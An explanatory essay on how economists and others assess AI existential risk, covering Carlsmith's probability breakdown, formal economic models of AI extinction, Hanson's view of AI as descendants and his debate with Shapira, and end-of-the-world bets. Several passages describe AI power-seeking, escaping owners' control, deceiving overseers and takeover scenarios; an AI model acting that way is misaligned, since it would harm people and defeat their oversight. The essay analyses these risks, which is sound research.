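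Cowen still opposed slowing AI development in March 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), he argued that America would lose the technological race if it either slowed AI development or nationalised it. Aschenbrenner had predicted in his essay "Situational Awareness" that AI companies would become part of a government-led national security project. Cowen had warned in 2023 that talk of doom would push AI in that direction, and he was now arguing against nationalisation, the most extreme version of such a project.

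By then Anthropic and the US Department of Defense were disputing whether the government should stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Intelligence officials already relied on Claude to interpret data and plan operations. Cowen was right that security officials would become important in AI policy, but they had reason to be interested in a system that could do this work whether or not anyone had warned them about extinction.

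## Cowen's demand for a published model, from April 2023

Cowen declined to argue with the pessimists on their own terms in March 2023, but two weeks later he proposed different terms. He asked GPT-4 to name the leading attempt to publish a paper on AGI risk in a leading science journal. The paper had to be refereed and contain "a formal model or calibration of some sort" working towards the conclusion that the risk is fairly high.

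GPT-4's answer listed a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which has no formal calibration, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is not a journal article. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen took this to mean roughly "nothing, there is no such paper". He had also asked people who ought to know, but none could name such a paper, and one replied "zero".

Cowen thought the lack of a published model was informative. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent, or even 30 percent, somebody should be able to model "the basic mechanics and interlocking pieces". In his view, people who think the whole world is at stake should be obsessed with building such a model, if only to convince everyone else. Alexander and Mowshowitz usually supply plenty of citations, but Cowen had never seen either of them point to such a paper or complain that there wasn't one. He asked young readers what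 they would infer from a similar gap in any other field. He added that none of this meant the claims about extreme risk were wrong.

How much anyone should infer from the absence of a paper depends on how likely one would be to exist if the risk were high. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that the risk is high at 30 percent. They think the chance that a paper would exist is 50 percent if the risk is high and 10 percent if it isn't. Finding no paper should lower their estimate to about 19 percent. But if few people work on the subject and journal editors dislike speculation, the chance of a paper if the risk is high might be only 15 percent, and the estimate would then fall only to about 29 percent.

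Cowen had looked at three papers and said they were "not close to counting": a report by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a paper on alignment by Richard Ngo and two co-authors, and a survey of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. He didn't explain what disqualified them. He anticipated that top journals might be closed or unfair, and suggested that rejected authors post their papers online with the referees' reports and then try a lesser journal.

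### "Model this!"

Cowen was more specific about what he wanted in another April post on Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He was responding to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and had put the probability of doom above 80 percent. In a later reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection, which will give them the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources that evolved creatures typically have.

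Cowen admitted that plenty of his own papers were strings of verbal arguments. But evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and he wanted one for AI risk with two assumptions. The first was that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants. The second was that people can offer AI systems contracts, as employers do. People might get the best possible result from systems that don't mind risk, while systems that do will work less than they should, but usually still a fair amount. If the systems stop working altogether, people will stop investing in them.

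The claim about risk comes from a standard result in contract theory. An employer can sell a project to the agent for a fixed fee. The agent then keeps whatever the project earns and bears every loss, so it has a reason to do the work as well as possible. This works only if the agent can pay for the losses, and no AI system could compensate people for killing them.

Cowen's first assumption also has a gap because, as Christiano had argued, a system could please its users for years and still be dangerous. Cowen said both assumptions held only in the early days of AI, or "for a while", but Christiano and Yudkowsky were mostly worried about what happens afterwards. Still, a model would be worth having because it could show how long the early period lasts and what ends it.

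Cowen also asked how well tested a model should be before someone in Hendrycks's position announces a figure above 80 percent, and ended by offering to talk Hendrycks down to 79 percent.

### The interview and the replies

On 15 May Cowen repeated the demand in an interview with the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He said that anyone worried about Covid or climate change can look at many models and compare them with data, but that 20 years of serious discussion of AGI had not produced a single model. He complained that people worried about AGI instead write very long pieces online that stack up arguments and raise anxiety.

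This claim was broader than the one he made in April, when he was looking for a refereed paper with a particular conclusion. Some readers objected that formal models, including some by Hanson, already covered when AI will automate the economy and how fast growth will then be. Others pointed out that AI does not kill anyone in these models. One reader built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. According to the reader, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. He evidently wanted some reason to believe a model's assumptions as well as an equation.

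Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, had replied to the April post in a comment that Cowen reprinted as Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023). He agreed that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk, and his own was under review at a leading machine-learning conference. But he didn't think a formal model would help much. He wanted to establish that it was a credible scientific hypothesis that AGI might seek power against its makers' wishes. He thought most people who found the hypothesis credible would want to investigate it, whether they put its probability at 10 percent or 90 percent.

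That is a good argument for research, which is cheap compared with the possible loss. It is less useful to supporters of a pause, who need some idea of how large the risk is, and it doesn't support Hendrycks's figure of 80 percent.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Others answered Cowen with structured arguments, in which a critic can see every step and say which one is wrong. The best known, which Cowen had already rejected, is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It divides the case into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

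| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
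| Some of the systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He chose 40 percent for the third premise partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them. He chose 40 percent for the fifth because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than the loss of all human power. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

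He also warned readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022 it was above 10 percent.

The structure can bias the answer. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the product. They may also judge later premises without properly imagining that the earlier ones have come true. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related objection, that Carlsmith asked what it takes to cause a catastrophe when he could have asked what it takes to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. Under the second framing, several things have to go right for people to be safe.

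Carlsmith tried a shorter version with three premises, which he put at 65, 35 and 20 percent, again giving about 5 percent. Nate Soares of MIRI put the same premises at 85, 95 and 95 percent, which gives about 77 percent. They disagreed only about how likely each premise was. *Existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a summary of a shorter version of Carlsmith's case, calls it "a rough quantitative model" that readers can use with very different probabilities.

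It is therefore a calibration of Carlsmith's judgements. A model of the mechanism would derive at least one of the probabilities from something else. Suppose companies release 1,000 different AI systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and tests catch 99 percent of the dangerous ones. Each system then has a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous and passing. The chance that at least one does so is

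1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent

If the tests catch 99.9 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent. If all 1,000 are copies of one system, they pass or fail together, so the chance is only 0.1 percent, but a missed detection would put 1,000 dangerous systems into use at once. This toy model leaves out nearly everything that matters, including what the systems would do next, but it shows that the risk depends on the variety of systems as well as the quality of the tests. Researchers could try to measure both. Carlsmith's multiplication cannot show the effect of variety, because its answer changes only when somebody changes their mind about a premise.

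*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI (2023)*, published that October, instead collected evidence for claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises. Better evidence can improve the inputs, but the result is still a structured argument.

### What economists modelled

Economists started to publish formal models of AI and extinction. On 26 May 2023, eleven days after Cowen's interview came out, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones presented one at Markus' Academy (2023), an online lecture series. He later published it as a refereed article, *The AI Dilemma*, in *American Economic Review: Insights* (Jones, 2024). Jones asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, if AI brings much faster growth but might kill everyone.

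The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) reported that a society with these preferences would accept a 33 percent risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, the acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less. Jones explained that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television and would rather have more years to enjoy what they own. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk goes back up to about 25 percent, because the gain is then in years of life too, and it makes no difference to people whether they die of cancer or of AI.

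Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked a similar question about an AI takeover. They compared welfare without a takeover, *W₀*, with welfare under an AI that shares human goals and keeps them, *W*. If a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals kills everyone immediately, a planner acting for humanity is indifferent when the probability of that outcome is

p = 1 − W₀/W

The table gives their results for growth of 30 percent a year after a takeover and 1.75 percent without one, when the planner discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year. A higher value of *θ*, their measure of risk aversion, means extra consumption loses value faster.

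| *θ* | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 42 years after takeover |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

The figures drop sharply between the first two rows because welfare has a ceiling when *θ* is above 1. The published results imply an assumption that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. When *θ* is 1.5, that puts them within half a percent of the ceiling, so even unlimited wealth could add very little to their welfare. If people instead consume 100 times the minimum, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6 percent, over 20 times higher. The very low figures therefore depend on how far above subsistence people are assumed to live, as well as on *θ*.

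Growiec and Prettner also modelled how a takeover could kill people. In one case, an AI maximises one kind of consumption but ignores another that people need, such as fresh water. Supplying water uses resources and adds nothing to the AI's goal, so the AI supplies none. This is the kind of mechanism Cowen asked for, but it begins after an AI with the wrong goal has taken over. As Garrett had said of a similar example, the conclusion follows directly from the assumptions.

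For the earlier steps they used four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that its goals, if right at first, later go wrong and cannot be corrected. Setting all four to 50 percent gives a P(doom) of 19 percent. They knew of no expert estimates for the four, described their own numbers as illustrations, and declined to predict P(doom).

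In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculated how much to spend on reducing the risk. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in most of the cases he tried, even when he gave no weight to future generations. He based the size of the risk on what many experts believe. The paper appeared in a book from the National Bureau of Economic Research. According to DT Next, the bureau collected the conference's papers there because journal review could have taken years.

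### Has anyone met the demand?

These papers don't meet Cowen's demand as he worded it in April 2023. Jones's first article is formal, refereed and in a leading economics journal, but he assumed a risk and asked what to do about it. Growiec and Prettner revised their paper after referees' comments, but they also assumed the risk. Carlsmith estimated the risk, but he relied on his own judgement and arrived at 5 percent, while Cowen was asking about 30 percent or more. Cowen's broader claim in the interview, that nobody had a single model, is no longer true if economic models of extinction risk count.

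Cowen's standard is also hard to reconcile with his March post. If nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, no model should persuade him that the risk is high, however good the journal. He could answer that people who put the risk at 80 percent are claiming to foresee a great deal and need to show how. That answer works against Hendrycks but is much weaker against Carlsmith, who published a low number and said how unstable it was. Covid and climate change are also demanding comparisons, since scientists can check those models against past outbreaks and temperatures. Nuclear war may be a closer comparison, because physicists can model what a bomb does, but the chance that a leader will use one remains a matter of judgement.

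The economists' results also make it less important to prove that the risk is high. A planner with *θ* = 1.5 would refuse a takeover at a risk of 0.3 percent, far below Carlsmith's estimate, while a planner with logarithmic utility would accept the same takeover at a risk of 40 percent.

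## Hanson's view of AI systems as descendants, from 2023

From 2023, Hanson questioned whether a future run by AI would be a catastrophe. He argued that AI systems will be our descendants, and that every generation has had to let its descendants take over and live by different values.

The idea is missing from *AI Risk, Again*, which Hanson posted on 3 March 2023. There he argued that competition between organisations keeps agency rents tolerable, and that people could still do well if AI made those rents two or four times as large. He developed the argument about descendants in a blog post that spring and in two essays for the online magazine Quillette, in April and August. It has four premises:

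1. Even without AI, our descendants would have values unlike ours and more power than we have.
2. AI systems will inherit much of what we value, so they are our descendants too.
3. Fear of them is therefore mostly fear of change.
4. Law and property can protect people while the change takes place.

### Values that would change anyway

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*, Hanson argued that human cultures vary enormously and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. He expected that all three will probably change more than 50 times faster within a century or so. At 50 times today's speed, someone who lived for twenty years after retiring would see a thousand years' worth of cultural change, and the people in charge by then would be "unaligned" in the same sense that people fear AI will be.

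Hanson listed three main differences between this future and a foom. A foom produces descendants from metal and mathematics instead of through sex and parenting, it happens much faster, and a single AI is less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of obsolete humans. A reader pointed out that "all humans die" was not on the list. The point about property partly covers this, but most people would list the deaths first. Young people with strange values normally take over because their elders retire and die of old age, and killing those elders would be a different matter.

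Many people told Hanson that they worried less about unaligned humans, because any human would share more of our values than an AI would. He said they couldn't explain why. He also pointed out that they were assuming human descendants would be much less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, however fast culture changed, and asked how sure they were.

People with nearly the same brains created every culture that anthropologists have studied, and all of those cultures had to raise helpless children. The anthropological record therefore shows how far values can change while human biology stays the same, but it is weak evidence about a mind without that biology. Hanson's premise does imply that banning AI would not keep today's values dominant forever. He admitted, however, that a peaceful retirement for the older minds was "far from assured" even if their successors were human.

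### What AI systems would inherit

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson called future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He defined a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and argued that most human genes in this sense have been in culture instead of DNA for at least ten thousand years. He also argued that people are now giving AI systems tendencies towards laughter, friendship, art, law and democracy, which those systems will tend to pass on when they help build better ones. Since natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, he thought fighting our AI descendants would be a huge evolutionary mistake.

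One of Hanson's readers asked him to imagine animals that adopt infants at random from their whole species. They would raise plenty of young, but selection would not favour the habit, because the young would mostly carry other animals' genes. Hanson could reply that adopters pass on their culture, but people don't have to want whatever evolution favours. He expected this last objection, and answered that few moral thinkers would approve of acting on a raw fear of someone who might be different one day.

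Hanson also compared AI to space travel. He thought it would be a mistake to keep everybody on Earth for fear that people in space might eventually outnumber and kill those who stay, since nobody lives in space yet and future space people would be descendants of people on Earth. But he allowed that some hostility might make sense for those who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Most parents are in that position with AI, because their children will be human. Hanson's answer has to be that AI systems will descend from everyone through culture.

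A more serious objection is that an AI might value nothing we would recognise. Hanson's list describes what developers want to pass on, but they may not succeed. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argued that the companies that make AI systems and their customers roughly choose the systems' values. He said they see those values in everyday behaviour, test them in unusual situations, and bear most of the harm from mistakes. A commenter on a LessWrong linkpost to the essay agreed, noting that GPT-4 behaved much better than the raw model or Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly had. The commenter thought it possible, but unlikely, that this was all deception.

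GPT-4's behaviour is good evidence that developers can shape a system they can test and correct, but weaker evidence about a system that people can no longer correct and that designs its own successors. If an AI is our descendant in Hanson's sense, its makers have already solved a large part of the alignment problem, so he cannot use the inheritance to show that the problem is small. He separately objects that many people take alignment to mean that AI systems should obey forever, which he compares to slavery, while a descendant could share many of our values and still refuse orders.

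### Fear of change

After four decades among futurists and their audiences, Hanson had found that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, and that they then usually reassure themselves that it is all science fiction. Chatbots had made that harder to believe. He thought that if people had understood past changes in advance, they would have voted against most of them, as he believed they had with nuclear energy and genetic engineering. He was afraid that they would now stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress ended.

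A reader replied that he and his friends welcomed new technology in general but worried about AI because humans had eliminated many less intelligent species. Hanson may be right about why most people are afraid, but that doesn't show that they are wrong. To show that this fear is a mistake, he needs to argue that AI systems will inherit our values or that law will restrain them.

### Whether law would protect people

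In his April essay, Hanson pointed out that working adults could kill all retirees and take their property. He thought fear stopped them more than altruism did. People who break the law fear punishment and disapproval, and those who start a violent seizure of property fear that they could become the target of the next one. He expected the same fears to restrain AI systems.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose humans own a share *s* of all wealth and a coalition of AI systems owns the rest. Seizing everything that humans own would increase the coalition's wealth by *s*/(1 − *s*). If a first seizure has a chance *r* of leading to another in which the members lose all they started with, they gain on average only if

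s/(1 − s) > r

| Human share of wealth | Coalition's gain | Risk of a later seizure that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

This supports Hanson in one way, because the poorer humans are relative to AI systems, the less there is to gain by robbing them. But the calculation assumes that the coalition's members could turn on each other. If one AI or many loyal copies of it hold all the power, *r* is close to zero and nothing deters them. The coalition might also value something humans hold, such as land or energy, above its market price. Legal protection therefore depends on whether there is a single winner, which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over in 2008.

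Hanson and Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, discussed the law in a two-hour debate in July 2024. Hanson said travellers check a country's crime rate, not whether its people share their values. Shapira brought up his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson agreed that people have to watch for sudden changes in the law. He said a week's visit to Germany might have been fine even in 1935, but someone who plans to retire abroad needs a longer forecast. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira added that he had meant Poland to represent the whole world, with nowhere to escape to.

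Hanson's best answer on how to make the protection last was that humans and AI systems should share courts, finances and politics. AI systems would then have more ties to people and find it harder to cut them out. He thought one of the biggest dangers was that people would treat AI systems as a separate category and give them separate institutions. Shapira thought sharing institutions would not restrain a far more intelligent group. He argued that humans share an economy because they can offer each other something and because they care about each other, but that they stopped using horses for transport once they had something better.

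Law protects only what people own, and most people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson acknowledged that if AI suddenly took over most jobs, most humans might starve without enough charity. He suggested insurance that would pay out only after such a sudden job loss, from a worldwide portfolio of assets such as hardware, energy and land. This could work if people bought it early and the insurers could still pay.

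In a comment that Panickssery (2023) reproduces after extracts from the April essay, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller worried about AI systems that are neither obedient tools nor citizens with rights. He imagined a government in a crisis ordering an AI to weaken an enemy's ability to attack. The AI follows the order literally and shuts down power plants, transport and dams, killing millions, and the enemy retaliates with its own AI. This scenario doesn't require an AI to rebel, so neither shared values nor property law would prevent it.

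### Below 1 percent and about 50 percent

In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his P(doom) at about 50 percent and Hanson's below 1 percent. Shapira published excerpts covering about 30 percent of the debate and added arguments he thought of afterwards, so his side gets more space and the last word.

Hanson reached his figure by multiplying the probabilities of seven conditions. A weak system has to become enormously stronger very quickly, across many kinds of task, without anyone stopping it. It must have goals of its own and act on them, escape its owners' control, and hold values different from those of its makers. Other AIs must also fail to notice and oppose it. If the seven conditions are independent and each has a 50 percent chance, the probability of all seven is about 0.8 percent.

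Shapira called this a known trick, because he could make safety look just as unlikely by listing everything that has to go right. Hanson told him to name an underlying event that would make the seven conditions occur together. Shapira named a very large gap in intelligence, since a system far cleverer than people would probably also defeat their monitoring. If such a gap has a 50 percent chance and each of the other six conditions then has a 90 percent chance, the chance of all seven is about 27 percent. Most of the difference from Hanson's estimate comes from whether the conditions are independent, and Hanson gave no evidence that they are.

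They also disagreed about timing. Hanson thought it quite plausible that humans would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100, while Shapira thought vastly superhuman systems could well arrive in three to ten years. Hanson asked why uncertainty should imply a 50 percent chance of everyone dying within a generation. Shapira gave no date for his figure in his announcement, so he and Hanson may have been forecasting different periods.

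These disagreements are all about facts, and they took up most of the published debate. But the two percentages also measure different things. Hanson's covers a sudden takeover by one system. It excludes the slower futures in his April essay, in which AI systems gradually come to own most wealth and humans are no longer at the centre of civilisation. It also excludes a revolt by many AI systems that kills most humans, which he called possible without giving a probability.

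In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, from 2026, Shapira still put P(doom) at 50 percent but P(foom) at 10 percent. If he means roughly what Hanson means by foom, at least 40 of those 50 percentage points come from slower routes, so refuting every foom scenario would remove at most a fifth of his estimate.

Shapira did not say how those 40 points divide between futures in which people die and futures in which they live on without power, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the gap comes from disagreement about facts and how much from different definitions. The definition could matter a great deal, because if Hanson counted every future in which humans no longer run civilisation, his long-run figure might be higher than Shapira's.

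### A peaceful handover and a quick takeover

After a peaceful handover, an economy that doubled every three months, in line with Hanson's forecast, would grow about 1,000-fold in two and a half years. Humans could go from owning everything to owning 1 percent and still be ten times richer. Hanson would regard this as a success for people and for their descendants. It would be an existential catastrophe only if what AI systems go on to do does not count toward humanity's prospects, or if permanent loss of control is bad enough in itself.

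Carlsmith's estimate shows how much this judgement can change a P(doom). The last of his six numbers is the chance that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, which he put at 95 percent. Someone who accepts the other five but lowers this one to 10 percent gets a total of about 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, while expecting the same events as Carlsmith. However, the loss of power Carlsmith had in mind was much less peaceful than the one discussed here.

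People might also be unhappy in a comfortable retirement. *Varieties of Doom* describes people living beside a benevolent mind that is better than they are at everything. They might be lonely as well as inferior, because others would prefer that mind's company to theirs. Hanson called finding meaning without work "a nice problem to have" and pointed out that rich people have often found meaning in sport, art and study. But those people could still have each other's company, and they usually had some influence over their society.

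A quick takeover that kills everyone is a much harder case for the descendants argument. Hanson conceded that this outcome would be suboptimal from the human point of view. Even if the AI had inherited human jokes and music, that would not make up for killing everyone alive. In this case, he relies entirely on his claim that the scenario is very unlikely.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predicted this kind of outcome in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An economist who wants to answer them has to dispute the danger itself, because calling the AI a descendant does not rebut the prediction. Smith made a different criticism in an interview with Shapira, saying that Shapira and Yudkowsky had achieved nothing in AI safety policy. He said they had made matters worse by speaking to officials in Washington as though they were debating on LessWrong. Shapira asked whether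 Smith was happy to see him failing, and Smith replied that Shapira was not examining why he was failing.

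## Bets and market prices as tests of belief, 2017 to 2026

Shapira and Hanson can give very different probabilities of doom, and neither loses anything if he is wrong. Caplan usually responds to such estimates by proposing a bet. A pessimist who wins a bet on the end of the world will be dead before he can collect, so Caplan has the optimist pay first. The pessimist can spend the money while the world lasts, and if it still exists on an agreed date, he pays back more than he received.

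### The 2017 bet

In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

Yudkowsky wrote the terms of the bet, and they are generous to Caplan. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if somebody in control of an AGI ends the world on purpose. A gradual loss of control like the one Christiano described could leave billions of people alive in 2030, in which case Yudkowsky would still have to pay.

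At first sight the odds show what Yudkowsky believed. Let *p* be his probability that he will never have to pay because AI has ended the world, and let *i* be the yearly interest rate, after inflation, at which he values future money against present money. He breaks even over the 13 years if

100 = (1 − p) × 200/(1 + i)^13, which gives p = 1 − (1 + i)^13/2

| Interest rate (*i*) | Chance of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
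|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

The same bet could therefore suit both someone who thought doom more likely than not and someone who thought it almost impossible. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank, doom would cancel that debt too, so *p* doesn't affect which loan is cheaper. The bet is cheaper if the bank charges more than about 5.5 percent interest above inflation.

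Caplan described his bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent, because at that rate he could double his money without the bet. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than the doomsday Yudkowsky predicted.

Caplan was also taking a risk that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay. One reader thought the most important question was whether both men would remember to settle. Suppose Caplan could earn 2 percent elsewhere and saw a 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky, if he survived, would never pay him. The bet would then be worth making only if Caplan put the probability of doom below 19 percent. His estimate was lower than that, but his taking the bet doesn't show how much lower.

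Yudkowsky said he asked Caplan to bet on humanity's survival in order to "exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability". In 2016 Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president, while Caplan kept winning. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds. But he added that when he had jokingly wondered how to use Caplan's luck, the most he felt he could reasonably ask for was that the world last until 2030.

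Another commenter said he had made a different bet with Yudkowsky in 2008. He had paid $10 and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody created a superintelligent AI that was not aligned and the world survived it. Leaving out interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if he gives that outcome a 1 percent chance. This bet tests the main disagreement more directly, because the date of AGI matters less. But it doesn't isolate his estimate of the danger, since he also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds such a system.

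### Later bets

Greg Colburn was the next person to take Caplan's offer, in 2026. Caplan (2026) reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colburn $250 and that Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030.

Less than four years remained, so Colburn was in effect borrowing at over 19 percent a year above inflation. Such a high rate made it harder to explain the bet as anything but a belief in doom or a gesture. If he discounted future money at 2 percent a year, he had to believe the chance of doom before 2030 was about 46 percent to break even. Caplan said the terms were much better for him than those of his 2017 bet. He also thought pessimists should find their side more attractive, because AI had developed faster than most people expected.

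Other bets are about how much AI will be able to do or how much it will change the economy. In these bets, both sides risk money, so the ratio of the stakes directly gives the break-even probability.

| Bet | What must happen for the first side to win | Stakes, first side against second | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett against Caplan | By 30 January 2029, an AI gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six latest midterm exams. | $500 against $500 | 50% |
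| Barnett against Caplan | By 1 January 2043, world output in some year is more than 30% above its previous peak. | $500 against $2,000, in S&P 500 shares at July 2023 prices | 20% |
| Holden Karnofsky against Caplan | By the end of 2044, world output in some year is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level. | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |
| William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen against Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | By the end of 2033, US output per person grows at least 15% within a year, measured from its previous peak. | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |

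The exam bet began when ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100 on Caplan's labour economics midterm, a D. Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, thought this was remarkable for a technology that could barely handle a sentence ten years earlier. Caplan was unimpressed. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He had reasoned the same way about strange predictions in 2017, but this time he could test the claim by grading an exam.

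OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. Barnett ran it on the same exam and gave it 66, as he reported in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan graded a separate attempt and gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029.

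If each exam had a 50 percent chance of an A, Barnett's chance of getting the five A's in six exams he needed to win would have been 7 in 64, or 11 percent. Three months later, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10 to 15 percent and attributed even that to luck, so the implied odds had almost exactly reversed.

Bryan Caplan refused to concede his bet with Matthew Barnett, and he still suspected that the exam or his blog post about it had been in GPT-4's training data. To test this, he gave the model an exam in April 2023 from a course he had never taught before. It scored 74 out of 90, the best result in the class. "This is the real deal," he wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). By July he thought Barnett would probably win. The bet's deadline is more than two years away.

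That same July, Caplan announced his *Explosive Growth Bet* with Barnett. Barnett expects that people will be able to copy AI workers much faster than they can raise children, which could speed up growth dramatically. Caplan answered that resources, distribution and above all politics would hold growth back. He asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade, although Barnett needs a rise of only 30 percent to win. They set the stakes in shares because $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right.

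The bet with Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, covers disaster as well as abundance. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explained that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. World output would have to grow about 7.2 percent a year to quadruple in 20 years. That output includes anything AI systems make for their own purposes, even in space. Caplan will judge the result.

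The value of money again complicates the odds. If AI made Karnofsky so rich that a dollar meant half as much to him as in an ordinary 2044, he would need a 29 percent chance of winning to break even, rather than 17 percent. If output had halved, a dollar would mean more to him. If AI had killed everyone, he would have been right but won nothing, because the stakes are void if either man dies.

The largest bet dates from August 2026. The economist Benjamin Moll and his opponents agreed to its terms on the social network X, and Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reprints them. The contract Moll (2026) posted excludes a rebound from a recession and counts only human beings in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

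In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a bet, with many more conditions, that the American economy would remain basically normal until 14 February 2029. He chose economic measures because, as Kling quotes him in *AI and the Economy*, people can keep moving the goalposts when they argue about AGI. DeBoer wins only if every condition holds. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18 percent, and output must be no more than 35 percent above its February 2026 level, which allows growth of up to 10.5 percent a year. The LessWrong commenter zeshen sided with him on everything except the condition that no official occupational category loses half its jobs. Some categories are so small that one could shrink that much without an upheaval.

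### What interest rates should show

Personal bets test the beliefs of a few people with small sums. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked instead at the investors who lend trillions of dollars to governments. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), they argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be much higher if those investors expected transformative AI soon. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that market prices already reflect public information.

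Suppose a borrower thinks there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will be dead next year and expects an unchanged income otherwise. If she borrows $10 at no interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average, so she will want to borrow at any interest rate below 100 percent. Somebody who expects to be very rich next year also has little reason to save. If enough people hold either belief, they save less and borrow more, and interest rates go up.

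In symbols:

r = ρ + δ + σg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's ordinary impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is growth in consumption, and *σ* measures how much people dislike having less in some years than in others. With *ρ* at 1 percent, no extinction risk, *σ* at 1 and growth of 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 3 percent raises it to 6 percent, and growth of 30 percent with no such risk raises it to 31 percent.

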